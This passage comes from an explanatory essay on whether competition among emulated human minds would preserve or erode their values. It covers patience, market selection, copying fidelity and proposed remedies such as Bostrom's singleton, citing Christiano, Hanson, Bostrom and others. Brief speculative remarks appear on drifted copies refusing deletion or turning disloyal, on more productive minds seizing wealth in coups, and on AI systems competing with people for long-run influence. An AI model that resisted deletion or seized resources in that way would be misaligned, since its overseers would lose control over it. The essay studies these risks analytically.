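| Strict | 1.1 | 100% | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The moderate lineage does best at spreading its founder's values. With other numbers, complete fidelity could do best. It probably would for routine work, because resets both keep values fixed and raise output. The case for moderate fidelity applies to decisions about learning, new software and new kinds of work, where changing nothing is safest for the founder's values.

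The table also shows a weakness in the argument. The careless lineage has far fewer copies with its original values than the moderate one, but more than nine times as many copies in total. If drifted copies are as productive and as careless as the others, careless lineages take over the population, whatever has happened to their founders' values. Selection would favour more care only if drift also harmed a lineage's growth, for instance because drifted copies stole from it or refused to be deleted. With these figures, the moderate lineage would outgrow the careless one if more than about five in eight drifted copies became useless and had to be removed. Drift might well do that much damage if it made copies disloyal, but not if it only made them indifferent to music.

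The best level of care would also vary with circumstances, and one conjecture is that it is lower near a frontier, meaning any large supply of resources that nobody has used yet. It could be a place, such as an uninhabited solar system, or a set of ideas, such as a new kind of processor. Lineages can multiply quickly there, so those that grab the most gain a lot from taking risks. Where the supply is fixed, each copy can leave only one successor on average, so they gain less from recklessness. An unfamiliar kind of frontier favours haste even more, because nobody yet knows how to test the minds that would work there. Frontiers can also reopen, since an area that one generation has used up may look almost untouched to a more capable one.

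This is speculation, and the step about fixed supplies needs more support. Even when the total number of emulations can't grow, a lineage that does the same work 10 per cent more cheaply will displace the others. Competition at subsistence wages could therefore reward risk-taking as strongly as an open frontier does. The pressure to take risks would ease once no remaining improvements were worth the risk.

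Space is the clearest example of a frontier where checking would be difficult. Millidge argues that a mind might not send a probe if it expected the probe's values to diverge on the way, since it would gain nothing from the probe's success. The rate of divergence would then limit how far a mind with coherent values could spread. Alpha Centauri is more than four light-years away, so an emulation there running at a thousand times human speed would wait over 8,000 subjective years for a reply from Earth. A lineage that refused to send copies under these conditions would leave the system to a lineage that was willing to send them.

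A nearer frontier would also open when the first emulations began to work. Even if firms find only a limited set of useful adjustments to emulated minds, as Hanson expects, the early ones would presumably offer the largest gains to whoever adopted them first, so haste would be most rewarding in those years. Once firms had found most of the adjustments, lineages could be careful again without falling behind, but many of the careful ones might already have gone out of business. The survivors would then be guarding whatever values they had ended up with.

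## The case that selection rewards patience and ignores the rest of a lineage's values

Dai expects competition to reward haste, but Christiano, his opponent in that discussion, expects the reverse over long periods. *Why might the future be good?* (Christiano 2013) argues that natural selection favours patience, so the world a thousand years from now will mostly reflect the wishes of people who care today what it will be like. The argument is about people and intelligent machines in general, but it depends on faithful copying, which emulations would have.

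### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

One lineage might want to fill the universe with happy people, and another might want to fill it with copies of itself. If the first spends everything on happiness now while the second buys computers, the second will soon own nearly everything. The first lineage can foresee this, so it will also earn, save, buy computers and defend what it has (or make a deal with others to stop the second from expanding), and leave most of the happiness for later. Until then the two lineages behave in much the same way, and because selection acts on behaviour, it gives neither an advantage.

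A lineage that mainly wants a comfortable week spends its money now and shrinks relative to both. Christiano concludes that selection favours lineages that put more weight on the future, whatever they want it to contain. In terms of Price's equation, the covariance with fitness would be positive for patience and close to zero for each particular long-term goal. But long-term goals wouldn't necessarily keep their original proportions. Owners copy emulations whole, so if the most patient original happens to love cathedrals, that love will spread along with her patience.

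On this argument, selection does not preserve ordinary wishes about the present. Christiano thinks that preferences about what happens to oneself will eventually die out, at least among people with a narrow idea of who counts as themselves. The accountant's wish for a quiet evening with friends puts her lineage at a disadvantage if it uses money a rival would have invested. Christiano accepts that most of what people want today concerns the near term, so his argument implies a large change in the average person's values even if every long-term goal survives.

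### Why it hasn't already happened

If selection favours patience, evolution has had plenty of time to fill the world with patient planners. Christiano thinks it hasn't done so because motives are short-sighted and inheritance is unreliable.

Hunger, fear and lust lead animals to multiply without reasoning from a distant goal. A squirrel that wanted to beautify the forest would gain nothing from that goal, because it couldn't work out that it first needed to survive and have descendants. Christiano sees something similar in organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake grow easily, but if they need growth for some other purpose, they find it hard to pursue without compromising that purpose.

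Parents who care about the year 3000 also can't reliably pass that concern on, since their children have values of their own. A foundation has the same problem because it can expand only by hiring, and new staff gradually pull it back towards the values common in the hiring pool. Selection can't build up concern for the far future when so little of it passes from one generation to the next.

Emulations would fix the problem with inheritance, at least at the moment of copying, but they would do much less about short-sightedness. An emulated accountant would have a human brain with human appetites, and copying her would not make her plan further ahead. Christiano's claim that selection would not discriminate between values applies to systems that expand because they can see that expansion serves their aims. Institutions, such as a trust that holds its savings, might make a lineage into a system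 of this kind even if none of its members were unusually far-sighted.

### How a small difference in saving adds up

Take two lineages that start with equal wealth and earn the same return on it. In each period the patient lineage keeps 99 per cent of its wealth and spends the rest on things it enjoys now, while the other keeps 97 per cent. If investment multiplies wealth by $R$ each period, the first lineage's wealth grows by a factor of $0.99R$ and the second's by $0.97R$. Dividing one by the other removes $R$, so after $t$ periods

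$$\frac{W_1}{W_2} = \left(\frac{0.99}{0.97}\right)^t$$

After 100 periods the patient lineage is about 7.7 times as rich as the other and owns 88 per cent of their combined wealth. After 200 periods it is 59 times as rich and owns 98 per cent. Shulman thinks a fast-growing emulation economy might double in about three weeks. If a period lasts that long, the first 100 periods take less than six years. The formula has no term for what either lineage is saving for.

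Emulations who earn just enough to rent their computers have nothing left to save or invest, so this competition would be limited to lineages that own something, such as computers, land or a template whose copies earn more than their rent. If Hanson is right about wages, many lineages might never be able to enter it.

### When markets reward patience

In what economists call market selection, trade moves wealth towards people who make certain kinds of decision. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that if one trader saves at the highest rate in the market and bets according to the true probabilities of events, that trader eventually owns everything. They describe the result in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007).

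What if the most patient trader has false beliefs? Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, answer this with a survival index. For trader $i$ it is

$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_{ik}}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the trader's discount factor, the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one. The true probability of event $k$ is $p_k$, and she believes it is $q_{ik}$. The sum is zero if her beliefs are right and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything. In the simplest version of the model, traders save a fraction $\beta_i$ of their wealth, so the lineages in the example above have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.97.

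Patience can make up for quite serious mistakes. Suppose both lineages bet on a fair coin in every period. The impatient lineage knows the coin is fair, while the patient one believes it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The bad bets cost the patient lineage about 2 per cent of its wealth a period, which almost exactly cancels what it gains by saving more. If it believed the figure was 55 per cent, it would eventually hold all the wealth. A patient lineage with some mistaken beliefs could therefore displace a better-informed one, and those beliefs would spread with it.

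These results assume that traders can bet on every event that matters to them and that the total quantity of goods stays within fixed limits. If traders can't make all those bets, optimists may push up the price of some asset so far that sensible investors choose to spend more now, and their share of wealth then dwindles. An emulation economy that doubled every few weeks would break the second condition for as long as the growth lasted.

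Blume and Easley find that in a growing economy, survival also depends on how quickly a trader's appetite for more declines. Two equally patient lineages might both have a discount factor of 0.99 and earn a return of 10 per cent a period. The first wants to build cathedrals, and values each doubling of their number as much as the one before. The second cares about its members' comfort, and values each doubling of its spending half as much as the one before. In the standard economic model of saving, the first lineage's wealth grows by 8.9 per cent a period and the second's by 4.4 per cent, so after 100 periods the first is about 71 times as rich as the second. This is an exception to Christiano's claim, because selection would favour goals that are hard to satisfy over goals that a modest fortune would meet.

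An insatiable goal can lead to ruin, though, if it encourages gambling. Hanson argues in *Evolved Desires* that selection favours lineages that are wary of risks shared by all their members and relaxed about risks that strike members separately. Dai disputed his derivation but gave a useful example. A cautious creature leaves 100 offspring. A gambler leaves either 1 or 1,000, with equal chances, and all gamblers in a generation get the same result. Gamblers average about 500 offspring, so anyone who wanted only to maximise the expected number would gamble. After ten generations with five good and five bad results, however, gamblers have $10^{15}$ descendants for each founder and cautious creatures have $10^{20}$. The high average comes from a few extremely lucky runs, and in nearly every history the gamblers become rare.

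Hanson inferred that, for shared risks, successful lineages would value a doubling of their numbers about as much as they feared a halving. Shulman replied that this reasoning applies to an endless series of gambles, but the reachable universe is finite, so a lineage might rationally trade a certain 1 per cent share of it for a 1 per cent chance of all of it. They didn't settle the matter, but on either view selection acts on a lineage's attitude to risk as well as its patience.

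*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models selection through population growth instead of investment. Families choose how much to work, save and consume, and the population grows until it reaches the most that its environment can support. Selection leaves people who act as if they gave every generation's wellbeing per head the same weight as their own. They save at the rate economists call the golden rule, which allows the highest consumption a population can keep up indefinitely. The population in Hanson's emulation economy also grows to its limit, so this model fits it more closely than a model of a stock market does.

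The economist Jason Collins notes in *Consumption and fitness* that the model implicitly assumes savers can keep what they save and pass it on, though theft and violence may often have prevented this. For emulations, the effect of such losses would depend on who lost most. A tax or thief that took the same share from everyone would leave the ratio between the two example lineages at 7.7, but rulers who confiscated the largest fortunes would take from the patient lineage first.

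### Why children lead to discounting and copies need not

The anthropologist Alan Rogers argued that impatience is what evolution should produce in a sexually reproducing species. In Rogers (1994), *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a mother can use some resource now or save it for her daughter, who will reach the mother's present age one generation later. The resource would do as much for the survival of either. But a rare gene that makes the mother save has only a one-half chance of being in the daughter. For the gene to break even, the daughter must get twice as much as the mother gave up. The break-even interest rate is therefore the rate at which savings double in a generation. If a generation lasts $T$ years and the population grows at rate $n$,

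$$i = \frac{\ln 2}{T} + n$$

Population growth affects the rate because one birth is a smaller share of a larger population. Growth was close to zero for most of human prehistory, so a 30-year generation gives a rate of 2.3 per cent a year. Rogers used 28.9 years, a figure from Taiwan in 1906, and got 2.4 per cent, which he thought agreed reasonably well with long-term interest rates.

The agreement may be luck, because Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, show that the prediction doesn't follow from the model. A mother aged 20 could save for her newborn to use at 20, which would need an interest rate of about 3.5 per cent, and a mother aged 30 could save for hers to use at 30, which would need 2.3 per cent. No single rate can satisfy both. They also object that Rogers values all children alike, although a child who receives savings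 has better prospects than one who doesn't. The figure of 2 per cent is therefore doubtful. Their corrected example still includes relatedness of one-half, so there is still a reason to care less about a child than about oneself, but it also includes survival chances that Rogers's formula leaves out.

Copying removes that reason. A more general form of Rogers's first term is $-\ln r / T$, where $r$ is the chance that the heir carries the trait that led to the saving. For a child $r = 1/2$, but for a fresh copy of the accountant $r = 1$, so the term is zero. The model in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* likewise gives an interest rate equal to the population growth rate when there is only one sex and nothing is wasted.

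Some discounting of the future would remain. Robson and Samuelson (2009), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, find that evolved creatures discount at the rate of population growth plus the death rate, and by more if disasters can hit many of them at once. In a population that doubled every three weeks, a lineage would need two copies in three weeks' time to make up for losing one today. That trade-off only keeps the lineage's share of the population constant, and every rival faces the same one, though it looks like extreme impatience. The death rate also matters less when anyone can restart a deleted copy from her template.

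In Hanson (1997), *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an online mailing list, he had already put these strands together and predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". (Bayesians are people who revise their beliefs by the rules of probability.)

Selection for patience may even have worked among humans, despite how unreliably they inherit traits. Stefanski and Trew (2024), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, start from evidence that patience differs between people, persists across generations and is associated with having more children. In their model, which includes these features, selection alone can explain most of the fall in interest rates over several centuries. Better-protected property could also have lowered rates, so the fall doesn't prove that selection caused it. But if they are right, Christiano was too quick to treat the human past as a case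 where selection for patience failed, because it may have been working slowly.

### Hanson's prediction that long views will win

In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson reaches a conclusion close to Christiano's by tracing how far ahead people have planned. Foragers seldom looked much beyond the present hunt. Farmers reliably saved grain for the winter and seed for the spring only after a lot of cultural selection, and modern organisations can carry out modest plans over a few years. Hanson expects competition to keep extending this range until the dominant organisations, families or firms care about the distant future and can plan for it. He thinks the day this happens would be one of the most important dates in history, and a very good one, because people now neglect the long run so badly.

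He also explains why it is taking so long. Someone whose five-year plan fails may lose her career, while someone with a fifty-year plan can retire before anyone finds out that it was wrong. Better forecasting methods might help, and emulations offer another remedy. An emulation that runs at a tenth of human speed experiences a decade as one year, so a lineage could put slow copies in charge of its savings. Hanson expects them to take longer views naturally. This would partly solve the problem of short-sightedness, which exact copying does not address.

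But Hanson expects long views to leave people less free. A person who cares only about the next 24 hours needn't work or even eat, and can spend the day making art. Someone who cares about the next decade has to keep a job and stay on good terms with others. A firm with slightly high costs can survive a year of competition but probably not several decades. *Long Views Are Competitive* concludes that people who care about the distant future should think much harder about their rivals and how little they will let them do. Christiano's patient lineage saves now so that it can pursue its goal later. Hanson's point makes it unclear when that lineage can start spending, since it will begin to shrink if its rivals are still investing. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson goes further and expects selection eventually to produce a direct desire for descendants.

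### Whether patient planners would survive long enough

In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai accepted that competent long-term planners might do well if they existed. He doubted that people could build any with stable values before further evolution changed what people wanted, or that such planners could compete with other kinds of rivals. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance that people would handle this at between 50 and 90 per cent. He was more confident that long-term planners could compete, because someone who can't reason about the future seems a weak rival in the long run, unless they first win some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else.

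Dai answered that the value-stable planners people can build in time "may be too inefficient to survive" among competitors with other designs. In the saving example, if the impatient lineage earns 10 per cent a period, the patient one loses its whole advantage once its return falls to about 7.8 per cent. It cannot make up the difference by saving more. Even a lineage that saved everything would gain only 3 per cent a period on a rival that saved 97 per cent, and there is no similar limit on how much more productive one kind of mind can be than another. Any resources the patient lineage spends on guarding its values reduce its narrow advantage further.

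Christiano's reply is right about the long run, but a lineage has to survive long enough to benefit from its foresight, and one that can't pay for its computers in the second year won't. A patient lineage could copy its rivals' methods for as long as the competition lasted, and presumably would want to. That works if the efficient methods don't change its goals. Emulations have an advantage here over the machines Dai had in mind, because nobody has to design a stable planner from scratch. A far-sighted person with a good template and a well-run trust might be enough, provided that emulations of ordinary human brains can still compete.

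Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, disputes a different part of the argument. Christiano expects humanity's long-term wishes, once people have bargained over them, to be only modestly worse than his own by his own standards, perhaps by a factor of 10 and probably not by 1,000. One of his reasons is that people tend to think in more socially admirable ways when they consider the far future. Crawford replies that religious and political fanatics care about the far future too. In one run of his model, people who care mainly about the present spread at a rate of 1. People with Christiano's values start at 1 per cent of the population and spread at 1.5, while a group of fanatics starts at 0.2 per cent and spreads at 1.8. The share with Christiano's values grows to just over 20 per cent, then declines as the fanatics take over.

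Crawford chose these rates for illustration and doesn't claim that fanatics would keep such a lead. He thinks nobody can say with confidence which group would spread faster. The example doesn't count against selection for patience, and if anything it illustrates the claim that patience can serve any cause. Fanatics would also lose part of their advantage among emulations. Crawford attributes their growth largely to recruitment in frightening times, but a lineage grows by copying its members, without having to persuade anyone. Fanatics would still keep any advantage they got from being more ready to seize power.

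He also doubts that people who care about the future would have more influence over it than people who don't. Those who care most know how much harm an irreversible step could do if they are wrong about its effects or their own values, so they hesitate. Meanwhile, someone with short-term aims may remake an institution for her own benefit and affect the next century without meaning to. This is another form of Dai's worry about haste. The saving formula can't address it, because it assumes that wealth changes hands gradually and that no one takes everything at once.

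### The stability that the argument assumes

Christiano's argument depends on goals passing from each copy to the next almost unchanged. A lineage that saves for cathedrals gains only if its heirs still want them. If 2 per cent of its wealth passes in each period to copies who no longer do, Rogers's $r$ is 0.98. The patient lineage in the saving example keeps 99 per cent of its wealth, but only 0.99 × 0.98, or 97 per cent, stays with copies who share the original goal. That is no better than the impatient lineage would do if its goals passed on unchanged.

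If the drifted copies remain patient, the lineage is still 7.7 times as rich as its rival after 100 periods, but only 13 per cent of its wealth belongs to copies who want cathedrals. Selection for patience could therefore happen exactly as Christiano describes even as the goals it was supposed to preserve changed. Patience has to be heritable for this selection to work, but that is a much weaker requirement than keeping a particular goal intact.

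Patience gives a lineage a reason to guard its values. Someone saving for a goal a hundred periods away should be willing to give up nearly 2 per cent of her wealth each period to prevent 2 per cent drift, while someone who plans a week ahead would pay almost nothing. But patience doesn't give the lineage a way to make its heirs faithful. The founder in Christiano's own example wants her foundation to last for generations, yet its staff still change what it does.

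## The case that competition replaces human values even in stable lineages

Suppose engineers solved the founder's problem, so that every copy in every lineage kept its template's values exactly. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) gives reasons to think that competition could still remove nearly everything people now care about. He argues that nobody has a strong reason to rule this out, though he doesn't predict it. Shulman had this paper in mind when he warned of a population that earlier people would consider devoid of value.

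### Outsourced minds and endless work

In Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, neuroscientists learn to separate emulated minds into modules for tasks such as arithmetic, language and planning, and to connect modules from different people. An emulated accountant rents an arithmetic module that is better than her own, then a language module, and eventually lets a specialist make decisions about her personal life. Emulations who insist on doing their own thinking may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they produce less and gradually lose out. The remaining economy could be extremely capable but contain no conscious beings.

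This would take much more neuroscience than Hanson allows for, and the most efficient bundle of modules could still turn out to be roughly a human mind, if each module has to be fitted closely to the others. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no reason to count on it. Human minds evolved under the limits of biological neurons, which wouldn't apply to software modules that anyone can copy and connect at high speed.

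His other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, needs no new neuroscience. Minds stay whole and conscious, but the ones that spread do only drab, repetitive work, perhaps "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Friendship, jokes, sport and music disappear because they aren't profitable. Hanson's emulations, who work twelve hours of each subjective day and then relax in comfortable surroundings, live in a mild version of this world.

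Bostrom doubts that showing off would preserve much of what humans value, such as music. Many animals use costly displays to prove qualities that are hard to see, as a peacock does with its tail. But a lot of display in nature serves mating, and emulations reproduce by copying. An employer could also have an auditor inspect an emulation's software directly, much as a lender checks a borrower's bank statements instead of his suit. And some displays have little value in themselves, such as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

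### What perfect copying leaves out

Bostrom agrees that copying errors needn't matter. Error-correcting codes can make them negligible, and a company can check several times that a new copy is identical to its source before running it. But an identical copy can still change as it learns and meets new ideas. Enhancements that are harmless separately may have unexpected effects when combined, as may modules taken from different minds. Preventing all such changes might require banning experiment, enhancement and reorganisation across society, which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself.

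He suggests one safeguard, a "safety pact". Before accepting an alteration, the accountant makes a copy of herself and gives it the authority to reverse the change within a set time if it thinks the altered version has become someone she wouldn't have approved of. This could undo a good deal of value drift if the copy notices it in time.

A pact between the accountant and her copies would not restrain a different original who already wanted to work and multiply. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would have themselves scanned, make as many copies as they could and happily give up leisure to make more. Their lineages could preserve their values perfectly and would spread faster as a result. Prevention alone could stop this only by keeping all such people out of the population, and he sees no way to do that that is both practical and ethical.

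### Dying out and being left behind

Bostrom calls minds "eudaemonic" if they are conscious and keep interests they pursue for their own sake. Competition could defeat them in two senses. They might lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero.

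A lineage can suffer the second fate without changing at all. Suppose the accountant's lineage owns a tenth of the world's computers and keeps the same number while everyone else's stock doubles ten times. Its share would fall to about one computer in 9,000. Ten doublings would take thirty weeks at Shulman's fastest rate of growth. Her copies would live as they always had, and might not feel that they had lost anything. Bostrom would still call it a disaster, because the matter and energy that went to the others could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cared only about the survival of their own lineage could reasonably disagree.

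Competition may have forced many hunter-gatherers to give up their way of life and left those who kept it a tiny fraction of humanity. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, considers it plausible that farmers got more food from each piece of land, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory, leaving foragers to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse nourished than foragers, so few people would have chosen this change for the species, but nobody was in a position to choose. Some foragers on remote islands, such as the Andamans, kept their way of life because farmers couldn't yet reach them by sea.

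Assadi calls a future of this kind "evolutionary", meaning that competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen beforehand. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi says that whoever lives in such a world will probably think it reasonable. Emulations selected for loving work would presumably approve of a world full of work, so we can learn little from their approval about whether the originals would have wanted it.

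### Whether a patient lineage could copy its rivals

Christiano's argument for patience suggests a reply. If renting modules or giving up evenings wins, a lineage that cares about the distant future will do the same and enjoy its evenings later. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, later discussed a version of this idea for people competing with AI systems. He considers the assumption that for any strategy such a system could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people of similar size has a matching one. He doesn't think this always holds. He worries, among other things, that people will hand their resources to systems with other values because it seems like a good idea at the time. Dai added in the same discussion that people may fail to copy a complicated strategy because they can't understand it.

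It is easiest to copy a rival when its advantage lies in what it does. The accountants can work through their evenings for a century and take them up again afterwards, as long as they still want them. Copying is harder if the best workers are minds that never wanted evenings, because the accountants would have to replace themselves. Bostrom notes that eudaemonic minds might survive only by losing their inclinations or suppressing them permanently, and permanent suppression is hardly better than loss.

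The lineage could avoid this by separating its owners from its workers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes this distinction in a talk called *Can goodness compete?* A parent who hires a security guard directs the guard's labour towards something the parent values, and needn't be good at guarding. Similarly, a few unaltered copies of the accountant could own a firm staffed by modules and workaholics, and spend the profits as she would have wished. They wouldn't have to compete as workers, but they would depend completely on other people respecting their property.

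Bostrom doubts that the owners could rely on their property rights. More productive minds might take the owners' wealth in a coup or through many small thefts, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour them. The owners could steal too, but he expects the more productive minds to gain on balance. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what somebody already owned. Most of the universe has no owner, and the minds that expand efficiently would reach it first.

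The owners would also have to keep their values for as long as they waited. If in each generation 1 per cent of them lost interest in everything but growth, and one in a thousand of those who cared only about growth changed back, the owners' share would settle at about 9 per cent, even if both groups grew at the same rate. Free-riding could reduce it further. A million lineages might all want music to exist in the far future, but each could reason that its own contribution would make no difference and spend the money on something else.

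Bostrom does describe a way for patient lineages to improve their chances. A war over resources would probably be fought between mixed alliances, rather than between the eudaemonic minds and all the others. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their motives. Coalitions would then compete for members, and a eudaemonic lineage that joined the winning side on good terms might be safe from then on. Bostrom regards this as a wasteful and dangerous way to reach a result that people could have agreed on at the start.

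Carlsmith is more worried about rivals with whom no agreement is possible. If two lineages are burning resources in a race to settle space, and both want those resources for something else, both would gain by agreeing to slow down. But a lineage that wants only to grow has no reason to agree. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner, and a lineage that wanted to build cathedrals there couldn't copy that strategy without destroying its building materials.

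How much this matters depends on whether defenders can hold territory in space against attackers. A commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that they can, and so expected unrestrained expanders to destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about a kind of war nobody has fought.

### Minds that want descendants as such

Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* that enough selection would replace long-term goals too. Evolution gave people a jumble of desires that led their ancestors to have children but often fail to do so in new conditions. As Bostrom observes, a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks. A mind that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to get them even in environments its ancestors never met. Hanson expects such minds to win eventually, whether they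 are biological or artificial, and whether selection acts on individuals, teams or whole communities.

He warns against confusing the spread of something you like with evolutionary success. In his example, someone makes the colour purple more popular. Unless purple helps the promoter's other traits to reproduce, people like the promoter become rarer and purple eventually declines with them. Similarly, a faithful lineage that builds cathedrals might add more every year even as its share of the population fell, until too few builders remained to keep up the work.

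One reader replied in *On Evolved Values* that "more descendants" is too simple, because genes also spread through relatives who aren't one's descendants. This matters for emulations because a copy who gives up her computer to a more productive sister copy leaves no successors of her own, but their shared template does better. Selection might therefore produce a wish to spread the template more than a wish for personal descendants, which would look a lot like the loyalty in Shulman's superorganisms.

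More recently, Hanson has written about what he calls cultural drift, which is different from value drift. He thinks the world's cultures have become too similar, change too fast and face too little competition to weed out harmful changes, so their norms drift away from whatever helps a society last. He treats falling birth rates as one result. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he asks whether emulations or human-level AI would have the same problem. He sees no reason for their norms to drift less than ours, and he is unsure whether their cultures would be more varied. But he expects much stronger selection, because wages would fall to subsistence and badly adapted groups could fail as they did centuries ago.

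So the cure for cultural drift would change values even more. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson expects the cultures of digital minds to move quickly away from earlier human ones and to dominate the world. He welcomes this, and objects to controls that would tie such minds to present human culture. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* adds that people might block the cure out of kindness, by giving AIs the kinds of protection from market competition that humans have. He and Bostrom largely agree about what unrestrained selection could do to human values, but disagree about whether anyone should try to stop it.

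### Changing what competition rewards

If prevention can't work, Bostrom thinks people should change which minds have the most successors. Laws and institutions already do this to some extent, since they affect who can afford to multiply. He thinks a ban on outsourcing would be crude, because many tasks are, by assumption, best outsourced. A tax on outsourcing and a subsidy for eudaemonic minds would still allow outsourcing where it was most useful.

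Suppose copies who do nothing but work produce 120 a day, and copies who take evenings off produce 100. Without a policy, the workers bid the rent of a computer up to 120, and the others lose 20 a day. If one copy in ten takes evenings off, a tax of 2 a day on each of the other nine pays for a subsidy of 18 to her. Both kinds then have 118 to spend on rent, and neither can outbid the other. A ban on all-day work would cut average output to 100. The tax is lighter when the protected group is smaller, which suits Bostrom because he doesn't want to eliminate the other minds. He thinks harmless ones could even benefit the eudaemonic ones by making the world richer.

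Hanson argues that under any government, selection favours those who are best at winning its support. Under this plan, an accountant who drew the subsidy and secretly worked through her evenings would have 138 a day, and her lineage would soon outgrow the honest ones. Inspectors might catch her, but lineages would then compete to satisfy or influence the inspectors. In a note added to his post, Hanson allows that there may be stable arrangements in which having the most descendants also serves other values. He doubts that anyone could maintain the right conditions for long. In *The End of Culture*, he proposes nearly the reverse of Bostrom's plan. Along with better government, he wants people to learn to value whatever helps their groups survive and spread.

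### Who could enforce the change

If only one country adopted the tax, it would fall behind its rivals, as Shulman expects of a country that bans hourly deletion, though more slowly. If its copies averaged 118 a day against a rival's 120, and the two economies grew in proportion, after 100 rounds of growth it would be less than a fifth of the rival's size. Bostrom concludes that selection would resume between countries, and that a country that foresaw this might abandon its policy long before anyone overtook it. He therefore thinks only a singleton, which has no competitors, could sustain the policy.

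Bostrom's remedy could be a world state, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code, if the code were shared widely enough and provided for its own enforcement. To last, it would need faithful successors. He suggests it could govern distant colonies by sending only settlers who fundamentally wanted to obey its basic laws and to pass that wish on. The remedy therefore depends on preserving values, although preserving values alone can't prevent the scenarios he describes.

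Assadi finds three conditions that might each stop competitive pressure:

- A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted.
- Separate powers could coordinate well enough to do the same. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one place a day, and they enforced the rules themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors, as remote islanders once did.

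Bostrom would count sufficiently strong and lasting coordination as a singleton, so only defence adds something new. Defence would suit Christiano's patient lineages, who could compete hard until they were safe and then live as they wished, though they might wait a long time. One reason to expect safety is that the expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies beyond each other's reach, but that is tens of billions of years away.

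If competition decides the future whenever all three conditions fail, then

$$P(E) \ge P(\bar G)\,P(\bar C \mid \bar G)\,P(\bar D \mid \bar G, \bar C)$$

where $E$ is an evolutionary future, $G$, $C$ and $D$ are world government, coordination and defensive advantage, and a bar means that the condition fails. The formula leaves aside extinction and takeover by AI. Someone who put the three chances of failure at 50, 60 and 70 per cent would have to give an evolutionary future at least a 21 per cent chance. Assadi offers no estimate, and argues only that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence. In fact three moderately hopeful guesses are enough to make the bound small: with a 20 per cent chance of failure at each step, it is under 1 per cent. But a low bound is little comfort, since a world government could exist and still let competition run, or collapse after a million years.

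A government strong enough to control selection could also be a tyranny, and with no rivals it might never fall. Bostrom and Assadi acknowledge this, and Assadi suggests that coordination between separate powers may be safer. Hanson's objection would apply even to a benevolent world government. He thinks stopping evolution is the only real way to keep present values, and that a civilisation that did so would risk slow decay.

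## How much drift testing and resetting can remove

Bostrom's world government would need settlers who keep wanting to obey its laws, and Christiano's patient lineages need heirs who still want what their ancestors saved for. Both would depend on emulated people, whose values change as anyone's do. A lineage's values could still be more stable than those of its members if it detected changes in them and reversed them in time.

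### Copying errors and experience

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Shulman wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, discusses whether an institution could keep its goals for millions of years. It is mainly about newly designed artificial general intelligence, but much of it applies to emulations. It distinguishes errors in a stored mind's data from changes that come with experience, as Bostrom does.

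Errors in the data are easy to correct. Suppose the accountant's file has a thousand trillion bits, and each bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in a year. A single file would pick up a billion errors a year. If the company keeps five files in different places and once a year corrects every bit to the majority value, an error survives only when the same bit has flipped in at least three of them. The chance of that is about 1 in $10^{17}$ per bit each year, so the company can expect one wrong bit in the whole file every hundred years. More efficient error-correcting codes do the same with less storage. A running emulation can use the method too, if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result.

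Error correction does not prevent changes that come from experience. If the accountant becomes less trusting after a client lies to her, it will preserve her new suspicion as exactly as it preserves the rest of her.

Forethought lists four things that change people's values: physical conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. An emulation's owner could give her a comfortable virtual body, choose her colleagues, and perhaps slow some effects of ageing. But an accountant can't do her job without taking in new information. Forethought regards much human drift as unnecessary, since these changes probably persist because they were useful to our ancestors. It suggests that engineers might modify emulations to drift less, but that could take a better understanding of the brain than Hanson expects anyone to have.

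It also points out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so two perfect copies of the accountant can come into conflict even if neither has drifted.

### How much adults' values change

The best evidence on how an unmodified emulation's values would change comes from psychologists who question the same people about their values years apart. They usually report the correlation between the two sets of answers, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the early answers don't help predict the later ones.

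*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The average correlation between people's answers about their values was 0.53 from one survey to the next, one to three years later, and 0.44 over the whole twelve years. Most of the gap between 0.53 and 1 more likely comes from people answering carelessly or reading a question differently than from real change, because real change would have had to be large in the first year or so and then almost stop for a decade.

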